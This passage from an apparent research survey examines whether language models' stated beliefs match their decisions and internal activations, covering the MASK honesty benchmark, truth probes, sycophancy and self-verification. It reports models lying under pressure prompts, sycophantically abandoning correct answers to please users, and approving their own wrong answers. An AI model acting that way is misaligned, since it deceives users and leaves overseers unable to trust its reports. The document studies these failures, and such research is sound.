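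For every case there were 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, one for a verbal rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for the range that contained the probability. The other 13 asked for decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to recommend screening. The remaining 12 came in matching sets of three, for example:

- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%
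- decide whether to screen, given that missing a case costs twice as much as an unnecessary screening
- accept or decline a bet that wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not

An agent that maximises its expected score should treat these three as the same decision. The other sets had break-even points of 20%, 10% and 5%.

For each decision prompt j, Smolin and Wilder assume that the log-odds of a "yes" depend on the log-odds of the hidden belief:

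ln(P(yes) / (1 − P(yes))) = α_j + β_j × ln(z / (1 − z))

The slope β_j must be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. A large β_j means the model switches sharply from "no" to "yes" as its belief rises, and α_j then determines where it switches. Suppose β is 2 and α is 1.386, the natural logarithm of 4. A belief of 60% has odds of 1.5, so the odds of accepting are 4 × 1.5² = 9, and the model accepts nine times out of ten. At a belief of one third, the odds of accepting are 4 × 0.5² = 1, so it accepts half the time. This is the right switching point for a bet that wins 2 or loses 1, because that bet breaks even at a belief of one third.

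The researchers required the numerical reports to average z, with some noise, so that z stays on the scale of a probability. They estimated the settings for each prompt on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three probability-type answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the three answers.

The main measure was concordance, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models did much worse. Neither a second hidden number nor more complicated curves noticeably improved the predictions, which suggests that one number per case was enough.

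For the strongest models, the formula also predicted kinds of decision that the researchers had left out when fitting it. They could fit it to two of the three ways of posing a decision and predict the third, or fit it to two domains and predict the other. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably in these tests. A formula that only summarised past answers to particular prompts would not be expected to predict new kinds of decision, so the strongest models' results are the study's best evidence that "belief" is a useful description.

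The best models' self-reports also predicted their decisions well. The stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined, so a tester who wants to know how such a model will decide can mostly just ask it for a probability. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their beliefs less well, and those beliefs were also less closely related to their actions.

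### Why the two sets of results differ

The studies by Pal and colleagues and by Smolin and Wilder count different things as inconsistent, so the second does not refute the first. For example, a model might accept a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 only when its belief is above 50%. At 40% it declines, giving up an expected gain of 0.2 points. Pal and colleagues would score this refusal as a departure from the best bet, but Smolin and Wilder could predict it perfectly, because their formula allows a different switching point for each prompt.

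Smolin and Wilder examined those switching points separately. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. These effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they show. Its switching points were also the closest to the instructed ones, so the improvement doesn't come only from a lenient formula.

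The experiments also differed in their models and methods. The strongest models in the earlier study were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smolin and Wilder put the relevant evidence in every prompt and asked the model to reason before answering. Pal and colleagues asked for forecasts of real events, gave the model only the question, and took some of their confidence figures from an immediate "T" or "F". No one has run both designs on the same models, so it's hard to tell how much each difference matters. The claim that models' decisions contradict their reports is still well supported for the models of 2024 and early 2025, but it now looks wrong as a general claim about language models.

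A model's report of what it believes is sometimes accurate. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models which way a market would move, when no one could have predicted the answer. As the prompt included more professional-looking market data, the share of responses that committed to a direction rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, while the stated probabilities barely moved. Invented data had about the same effect as real data: in one comparison, 24.5% of responses committed without the added data, 36.8% with invented data and 37.6% with real data.

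This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's result. In their terms, the display seems to change α, the model's readiness to act, but not z. They wouldn't have detected this effect because they kept the format of the evidence the same within each domain. A user who knows a model's probability can therefore predict its decision well when the format is familiar, but may be badly wrong when it changes.

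Longer tasks are another gap in the evidence. Smolin and Wilder test only single choices between two options and leave longer tasks to future work. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models in strategic games earned less than they would have by responding optimally to their stated beliefs. A model can thus have a usable belief about a hidden fact in the game and still fail to choose a good move, which is harder than deciding whether to accept a bet.

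Coherence also doesn't establish that the belief caused the decision. The model sees the same patient profile in every prompt, so it might work out the risk anew each time and get similar results, as two doctors using the same formula would. This hardly matters under the working definition of belief, since the state that explains the answers could be a stable way of assessing patients, but it does matter to someone who wants to change the decision by changing the belief. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tests for a causal link more directly, in a simple grid world, by altering a model's written reasoning or its activations and checking the effect on its actions.

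Finally, Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the model no reason to hide what it believed. A model whose reports match its decisions about kidney disease may still misreport its beliefs when its instructions reward saying something false.

### Statements under pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when a model has such a reason. It extends the earlier definition of a lie by requiring that the model intend someone to accept the statement as true. The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each built around a proposition with a checkable answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

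The testers first give the model a human-written pressure prompt that makes a false statement useful without directly ordering the model to lie. The prompt might ask for a press statement or a grant proposal that would look better with a different figure. Separately, the testers ask the model a neutral question about the same fact three times, telling it only that it is a helpful assistant. If the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict or show no knowledge, they record "no belief".

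Another language model reads all the responses and works out what each one implies about the proposition. A program then compares them. If the tested model says under neutral questioning that the rate was above 5% but writes under pressure that it was below, the program records a lie. If it says below 5% both times, it counts as honest but inaccurate. Separating honesty from accuracy is the main advantage over truthfulness benchmarks, on which a model can improve just by learning more facts.

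The table shows six of the roughly 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested. The second-to-last column is calculated from their figures and excludes cases where the model was evasive or had no recorded belief.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as a share of honest and lying cases | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 72% | 71.6% |
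| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% | 23.0% |

Every model was honest in less than half of the examples. Repeating the same pressure prompt led models to lie on more of them. In ten attempts per example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied at least once on 42.1% of the examples, and GPT-4o on 63.0%.

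Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower scores are partly due to the scoring method: honesty is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model gets credit whenever it has no belief to contradict. A reader of the forum post *The MASK Benchmark* objected that this favours small models. In the table, Llama 3.2 1B has by far the lowest rate of lies, but it lied in about half of the cases where it was either honest or lying.

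When Ren and colleagues excluded the "no belief" cases, the correlation between honesty and computing power became weaker but stayed negative. The correlation disappeared on the measure that counts a lie in any of ten attempts. In a footnote to the post *The MASK Benchmark*, they say they aren't confident that honesty falls with scale, only that it doesn't improve. Their claim covers models up to early 2025. Scale Labs runs a leaderboard on a private part of the dataset, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a one-person project to run the 1,000 public examples on newer models. The 2025 lie rates shouldn't be applied to late-2026 models, whose training and size are different.

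### Is the neutral answer the belief?

MASK treats the model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and compares that answer with what the model says under pressure. The benchmark therefore still relies on self-report, and on the assumption that the answer given without pressure is sincere.

That assumption is reasonable for most of the examples, because the questions concern settled facts, the model has no obvious reason to misstate them, and its answers have to agree across repetitions. Smolin and Wilder cite MASK as a study that needs models to have beliefs that can be elicited. Their results support the assumption to the extent that the probabilities models gave when asked plainly predicted their decisions well. The predictions were much better for strong models than for weak ones, so the support is weakest for the smaller models in the benchmark. Their study also did not compare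 plain answers with statements made under pressure.

Ren and colleagues tried to confirm the lies they recorded. After GPT-4o responded to each pressure prompt, they asked it whether it had lied, wording the question to take the model out of its role and remove the pressure. Excluding evasive responses, its replies agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of cases. This is some evidence that the model can recognise when its statement under pressure differs from its neutral answer. It can't be independent evidence that the neutral answer was the belief, because the follow-up is another self-report under reduced pressure. If training has taught a model to give a particular false answer whenever no one is pressing it, both the neutral question and the follow-up will give misleading results.

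A model might learn from its developer's raters to say that a product is safe, yet steer people away from it when advising on purchases, which suggests that it believes the product is dangerous. If a pressure prompt then led the model to write that the product is dangerous, MASK would record a lie, even though the statement matches the belief its decisions imply. MASK would record the model as honest if it kept calling the product safe under pressure. There is no evidence that this is common, and it is unlikely for the poverty rate. It is more plausible for topics on which developers have trained models to give approved answers, including what models say about themselves.

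Pressure prompts can also produce false statements that aren't quite lies. Many of them put the model in a role, and one group consists of requests for disinformation, which would deceive its readers but not the person who asked for it. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional settings for this reason, but they built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and didn't check each response for it. Some cases labelled as lies may therefore be closer to the role-play discussed earlier, even if they would do the same harm once published.

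The benchmark barely accounts for degrees of belief. A model that assigns a fact a 55% probability may answer the neutral question the same way three times, particularly if its sampling temperature is low, and then contradict that answer under mild pressure. MASK counts this as a lie, just as it would if the model were 99% sure. In another group of examples, the pressure prompt supplies the relevant facts and there is no neutral question. Ren and colleagues assume that the model believes what its instructions tell it, which is usually safe, but they don't test this. The automatic labels also add some error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the final result matched the automatic one 86.4% of the time.

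A tester could strengthen MASK by adding decisions to the neutral questions. For example, if a model says the poverty rate was above 5%, the tester could check whether it also accepts a bet on that and budgets for an aid programme accordingly. If its decisions match its neutral answer, that answer is harder to dismiss as a learned phrase. The benchmark shouldn't record a lie in examples where they don't match. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended something similar in 2023 for cases where a model may have an incentive to misreport. Adding decisions would help most with models that misreport out of habit. A sophisticated enough model that was trying to conceal a belief could choose bets that match its false reports, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their tests wouldn't rule this out.

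## Comparing reported beliefs with internal activations

A model could pass every test of its answers and decisions by choosing bets that match a false report. Activations provide a different kind of evidence because the model computes them before it produces its output. If some pattern in them marks statements as true or false, a tester can compare that pattern with what the model says about those statements.

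### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, a researcher collects statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). The researcher runs each statement through the model and records the activations at one layer for the last token. Earlier tokens can't reflect the whole statement, because information only flows forwards through the text. The researcher then trains the probe on these activations and their labels, without giving it the text.

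Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a linear probe:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (h − μ)))

Here h is the list of activations for a statement, which has 4,096 numbers in the Llama model they mainly study. μ is the average of these lists over the training statements, and w is a list of weights. The probe multiplies each entry of h − μ by its weight and adds up the results. A total of 0 gives a probability p of 50%, and a total of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts w until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Researchers call w a *truth direction* because activations further along it look more like those of true statements.

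A probe trained only on statements about cities might learn something about cities rather than truth, so researchers also test it on a new topic. Levinstein and Herrmann did this with LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. Their probes were small neural networks, following a design by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell. They trained each probe on six sets of statements and tested it on a seventh. Accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, but the highest figures were for a set about capitals that overlapped with one about cities.

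### Finding truth without labels

This method needs labels, so it is restricted to statements whose truth people already agree on. Nobody can cleanly label "France is hexagonal" or a claim about how the minimum wage affects unemployment, but these are the cases where we would most like to know a model's view.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore did without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs of opposites, such as a question answered "yes" and the same question answered "no". A probe gives one member of the pair the probability p⁺ and the other p⁻, and training minimises the average of this loss:

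loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises this. Two values of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ doesn't change the loss, so the method sorts statements into two groups without identifying which group is true. The tester has to decide that, so the worst possible accuracy is 50%.

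The method often reached more than 80% accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers. It reached only 62% on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as the GPT and LLaMA models.

The probe's numbers don't measure the model's degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving to 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the model is. A probe trained with labels could also extract accurate probabilities from activations that the model uses differently or not at all. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a similar case, in which someone forecasts stock prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his predictions. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they are the opposite of what he believes.

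### Failures on negation

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested their labelled probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained only on affirmative sentences were right on 37% to 41% of the negated science facts, compared with 81% to 83% of the affirmative ones. They then added the affirmative versions of the test sentences to the training set, along with 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

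About half of the negated sentences were true, so an accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The probes must have learned to detect something that tends to give the wrong answer when a sentence contains "not". For example, a probe that detected whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together would wrongly label "The earth does not orbit the sun" as true.

Contrast-consistent search failed in another way. On pairs made of a sentence and its negation, the probes achieved a very low loss but only 50% to 57% accuracy. At the model's last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation, which satisfies the loss almost perfectly. Burns and colleagues try to remove this difference by normalising the activations of each half of the pairs separately, but that didn't work here. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised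 Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that even when normalising removes the most prominent difference between the halves, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

These results illustrate the earlier objection that many features besides truth satisfy the rules of coherence. Labels don't remove the problem, since other features can fit the labels just as well. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to an image classifier that learns to tell cows from camels by the grass or sand around them. More varied photographs would fix the classifier, but we can't vary the statements as freely, because we soon reach ones that nobody can label.

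### Whether newer probes transfer

Poulis and colleagues found that how well probes handle negated sentences depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on affirmative sentences from layer 4 onwards. But at layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. By the middle layers they handled both kinds well. This can't fully explain the earlier failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model. Their model, probes and statements also differed.

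Probes also transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check. One task used sentences like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82 on it, but a probe trained on a version with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same five-city sentences. The activations contained the information, but not along the direction that worked for two cities.

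The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction became almost unrelated to the one for the statements alone. Questions like this also helped some probes generalize. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities when the prompt had no such question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 across three prompts that asked for a judgement. The experiments used models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and did not compare the probes with the models' answers.

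Some apparent transfer, or failure to transfer, may come from the wording of the statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures this by training classifiers on the words alone. A classifier trained on sentences of the form "x is larger than y" got every "x is smaller than y" sentence wrong, presumably because it had learned that sentences starting with a large number are usually true. On the same transfer, a probe published by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark scored 7% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 55% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's probe did little better than the words-only classifier. The larger model's 55% is far above that classifier's 0%, though it is close to chance. Within a single set of statements, wording usually predicts truth hardly better than chance, so probes that succeed there are probably getting their information from the model.

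Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report a more optimistic result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. The probes trained on each kind worked well on the others, including the one trained only on facts about invented worlds.

The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD in mathematics, and preferred a particular answer. The probes barely distinguished cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

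A probe trained on every kind of example did well on all of them, so the model has a general direction. But pushing the activations of a smaller Llama model along a general direction slightly reduced its preference for correct answers, while pushing them along most subject-specific directions increased it. A probe may therefore be able to read the general direction even though the model doesn't use it to choose answers. If so, the direction doesn't meet the requirement that a belief be used.

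Post-training seems partly responsible for the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC on sycophantic lies of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter model before post-training and 0.62 after it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) discusses the idea that models infer what sort of agent is likely to have produced a text, including how truthful that agent is. This could explain the drop, because a probe that partly tracks the type of speaker would do badly when a normally truthful assistant flatters someone.

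### Why a probe and an answer disagree

A probe and a model's answer can disagree for reasons other than the model knowing the truth and lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether Sting, the singer of The Police, is a police officer, while a probe on its activations favours "no". They distinguish three patterns of disagreement, based on the confidence of the probe and of the model's answer.

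In *confabulation*, the answer is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. The model might put 95% on "yes" while the probe puts 55% on "no". The probe gets credit for a correct verdict, but there is little sign of hidden knowledge. (Farquhar and colleagues used the same word for answers that are wrong and arbitrary.)

In *deception*, the model's answer is confidently wrong while the probe is confidently right, for example 95% "yes" from the model and 95% "no" from the probe. Liu and colleagues use this name because earlier researchers did, but they don't claim that such a model intends to mislead anyone.

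*Heterogeneity* means that, across many questions, the probe does better on some and the model's answers do better on others. The probe can therefore do better on average and still do worse on particular questions.

The experiments used GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models that had only been pre-trained. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on questions with two possible answers. The final column shows the accuracy of a weighted average of the two probabilities.

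| Questions | Direct answer | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| True and false factual claims | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration on uncertain items, not from a larger number of confident correct verdicts. Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. The deception pattern was common only for the factual claims, where the probes also made many errors. Direct answers about those claims were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed the result substantially.

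The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models had to answer without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on the factual claims, but less accurate by 1.7 on the web searches. So when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the reason may be that the model had not learned how to do the task, rather than that it was concealing a belief.

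### Facts a model ranks correctly but never states

A probe can reject a wrong answer just by detecting that the model is unsure, without any information about the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, use a stricter test. They collect many possible answers to one question, score each of them, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

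A model has *hidden knowledge* if scores from its activations give a higher average K than any score based on its output probabilities. One test question asks which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
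| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually write "BMW". When asked about each answer, it accepted both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" with 98% confidence. Only the probe ranked both correct answers above the others. But it gave even "Volvo Buses" a probability below 50%, so a tester who used it to judge each answer separately would have rejected all six, including the two correct ones.

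The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. Across the three models tested, K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best output score. The gap was smallest for Llama (14%) and largest for Gemma (57%). The best output score was always P(True), so asking a model to check an answer recovers some knowledge that it doesn't show when writing one. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

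The probe was trained on other questions, so it couldn't have learned these answers in training. But, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison, it had labelled examples that P(True) lacked. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only three output scores in full, and a better way of asking the model might narrow the gap.

These hidden rankings hardly count as beliefs. Under the working definition, a belief has to explain the model's judgements and decisions, but the ranking of "Volvo Buses" explained neither what the model wrote nor how it judged "BMW Group". The ranking looks more like information the model has stored but fails to use.

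### Why models seldom retract wrong answers

A model can also stand by a wrong answer when it has the information to reject it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, asked models questions such as to name a politician born in New York City. One wrong answer was Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago. They kept a wrong answer only if the model contradicted it when asked separate questions, such as where Clinton was born. They then showed the model the original question and its answer, and let it continue writing to see whether it would take the answer back.

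The three models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, retracted between 11% and 26% of their wrong answers to questions like this one. On questions that asked them to name a particular person's child, they retracted between 1.5% and 15%. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often correct themselves as they write.

Yang and Jia tested whether the models were concealing knowledge that their answers were wrong. If so, the activations should mark "Hillary Clinton" as wrong even when a model does not retract it. The researchers trained probes on unrelated trivia and science questions, then applied them to the activations just after the answer. The probes did poorly at separating right answers from wrong ones, but were much better at predicting which answers the model would retract. When a model did not retract a wrong answer, the probes tended to score that answer as true.

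To test whether this state affects retraction, Yang and Jia subtracted the average activations for incorrect answers in the probe's training data from the average for correct ones. They then added this difference to the activations at the last token of a new answer, or subtracted it from them. Adding it reduced retractions almost to zero. Subtracting it made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, but didn't make them better at telling incorrect answers from correct ones. In one test with Llama, about half of the retracted answers were correct.

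Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama normally stopped right after 74% of its answers. Adding the difference raised this to 99%. When the difference was subtracted, Llama stopped after less than 1% of its answers and went on to mention details like a birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Even with the activations unchanged, putting "is" after the name to keep the model writing raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57%. This didn't help with the questions about people's children.

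These results suggest that the model temporarily believes its answer rather than concealing the truth. It has stored Clinton's birthplace but hasn't connected it with the answer it just gave, like someone who names a politician too quickly and would notice the mistake if asked where she was born. In the terms used earlier, the model holds the temporary belief in the conversation and the birthplace in its weights. The same thing could explain some of the contradictions that the MASK benchmark records as lies, because a model that makes a false statement under pressure may represent it as true in its activations at that moment.

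Calling what the probe measures a "belief" is still an interpretation. The direction might represent how natural an answer sounds, or how likely the model is to move on. But a probe that had simply failed to transfer would not have predicted retraction, and changing an irrelevant feature would not have controlled whether the model retracted. These results are better evidence that the state is a belief than a correlation with truth alone would be. After Yang and Jia trained Llama to retract wrong answers, the original probe's scores also matched the facts more closely.

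### What a probe can add to a self-report

A probe can measure a model's state while it is giving an answer, which a later question can't do. Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement is correct changes the activations, so a probe reading and a self-report can differ without either being wrong. A probe can also show that a confident answer came from an uncertain state, or give a high rank to an answer the model never writes. When a model claims it knew its answer was false, a probe reading taken while it was answering is evidence for or against that claim.

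A probe's result depends on the researcher's choice of layer, token, prompt and labels. Friedman and Duede mention a model trained on the board game Othello, for which probes gave very different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Similarly, a researcher who probes for truth may instead find the closest thing to it that the model represents, such as what experts commonly believe.

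The labels cause a further problem when we want to know what a model believes rather than what is true. Suppose a model wrongly believes that Bruce Willis's first name is John. A probe that measures belief should mark "John" as true, but training on factual labels would penalise it for doing so. Researchers can reduce this problem by using only facts that the model seems to know, as Gekhman and colleagues mostly did. However, they relied on the model's output to decide what it knew, by checking whether its most likely answer was correct.

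Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly miss sycophantic lies, so a tester needs examples of such lies for training. To label the examples, Ying and colleagues treated the model's answer to the plain question as its true belief. A probe trained on those labels can detect when the model departs from that answer, but not whether the answer was sincere.

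## The circularity objection to self-reported belief

Several of the checks so far rely on the model's own word. Ren and colleagues take a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief, and Ying and colleagues used answers of the same kind to label sycophantic lies. But if we doubt what a model says, it seems circular to settle the doubt by asking it again. The objection runs as follows:

1. We want to know whether a model believes a statement it generated.
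2. We ask the same model, and it generates a verdict on the statement.
3. The verdict is evidence only if we have some reason to think the model is reliable on that sort of question.
4. The verdict can't supply that reason itself.
5. So the verdict alone is no evidence of what the model believes.

Critics can support this conclusion with three objections, which are easily confused. The *shared-error* objection is that the same weights produced the statement and the verdict, so whatever made the statement wrong will probably make the verdict wrong too. The *self-model* objection is that a model with no representation of its own beliefs has no basis for reporting them. The *regress* objection is that the verdict is also generated text, so it needs the same check as the original statement.

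A model can be open to one of these objections and not another. It could keep a perfect record of its own beliefs and still repeat all of its mistakes. A model from another developer might not share those mistakes, but it would have no record of what the original model believed.

### Shared errors

Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, then judges whether each answer is right, with 80% accuracy. If its 20 misjudgments fall at random, it approves about 64 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so about 94% of the approved answers are right. If it misjudges exactly the 20 answers it got wrong, it approves all 100, and its approval doesn't help us distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

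Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement *verifier gain*, defined as the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It is 14 percentage points in the random case and 0 in the other. They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to factual questions. Gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when a model from another family checked them. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models.

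Part of the reason may be that strong models have already checked their work. Phrases like "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model misses a mistake once, it is likely to miss it again. This explanation is less worrying than a bias towards the model's own text, but it makes the extra verdict no more informative.

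In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap more directly, using six small open models that answer questions about medical images. The models judged answers in new conversations, without being told which model had written each one. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each error was in general, all six models favoured their own mistakes, with odds of acceptance 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' mistakes. If a judge would accept another model's mistake half the time, it would accept its own about 70% of the time at the lowest ratio and 90% at the highest.

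When the models solved the problem again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they still made the same error, or one compatible with it, 79.0% of the time. Asking a different question helped more than hiding the answer. Jin and colleagues had the model turn a disagreement between two answers into a small visual test, then apply the test to the image without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. So the same weights can provide partly independent evidence, as long as the new question doesn't require the step that went wrong.

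The errors probably overlap because a model's own mistakes tend to be ones it finds plausible. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model accepted about 98% of its own right answers and 60% of its own wrong ones, as calculated from the published figures with the standard formulas for separating accuracy from bias. When it saw wrong answers it hadn't written, it changed 75% of the plausible ones, 93% of the clearly wrong ones and 99% of those that belonged to a different question.

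Not all larger models have this weakness. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check one another's advanced mathematics. Gemini was worst at spotting errors in its own work, but Claude spotted its own errors more easily than those of the two stronger models.

These results are about whether a model's verdicts are true, not whether they reveal its beliefs. A model that reaches the same wrong diagnosis 79% of the time without seeing its earlier answer behaves much as a model with a settled false belief would. The shared-error objection is therefore strong against using a model to check its own facts, but much weaker against using its verdicts to find out what it believes.

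### The driver and the fuel gauge

Epistemologists discuss a similar problem with instruments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right. After many such readings, she infers from its flawless record that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning *bootstrapping*, and it doesn't show her that the gauge is reliable, even if it is.

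Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, suggests that one flaw in Roxanne's procedure is that she could have known in advance it would never count against the gauge. An investigation that can't undermine a conclusion can't support it either. He compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man and orders him to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he doesn't. The king can't learn the answer this way, because he will hear convincing stories in either case.

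If a model approves every answer it gives, a tester can't learn from its approval whether an answer is right. Most models do reject some of their own answers, and ChatGPT even rejected a sum it had got right. Roxanne could never find such a conflict, because she checked each reading of her fuel gauge only against that same reading. Asking a model about its own answer is more like reading the gauge a second time, which can show that the readings are inconsistent but can't detect a gauge that is stuck on "full".

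Asking a model whether its self-reports are accurate is a poor check, because an accurate model and a consistently inaccurate one would both say yes. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, describes Raymond, who visits an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight. Knights and knaves will both say yes, and so will about half of the fools.

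Barnett argues, with qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about itself. Raymond shouldn't trust the stranger on any subject until he has some reason to think the stranger is reliable. If so, a model's verdicts on its own answers, like its claims about history, need evidence from another source that the model is reliable. That seems right about justification, but the medical results suggest that a model that reliably judges other people's answers may not reliably judge its own.

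Roxanne could check her gauge against outside evidence by putting a dipstick in the tank. The equivalent for a language model is a set of questions with known answers, which Kadavath and colleagues used to show that P(True) can be well calibrated. This test isn't circular, because the answer key doesn't come from the model.

But we most want a model's verdict on questions whose answers nobody can check, and these may differ in important ways from the ones we can check. Jin and colleagues found that five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones. Someone who had tested the models only on general questions would have trusted their medical verdicts far too much. The researchers could find this difference because they had answers to both kinds of question.

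We can't avoid extrapolating, with models or with anything else. If we had to prove a source reliable before using it, we would need a second source for the proof, then a third to prove the second reliable, and would end up knowing nothing. It is more reasonable to require that the questions whose answers we have checked resemble those we haven't in subject, difficulty and any incentive to misreport. Forecasts are useful here because nobody can check them when the model answers, but anyone can later.

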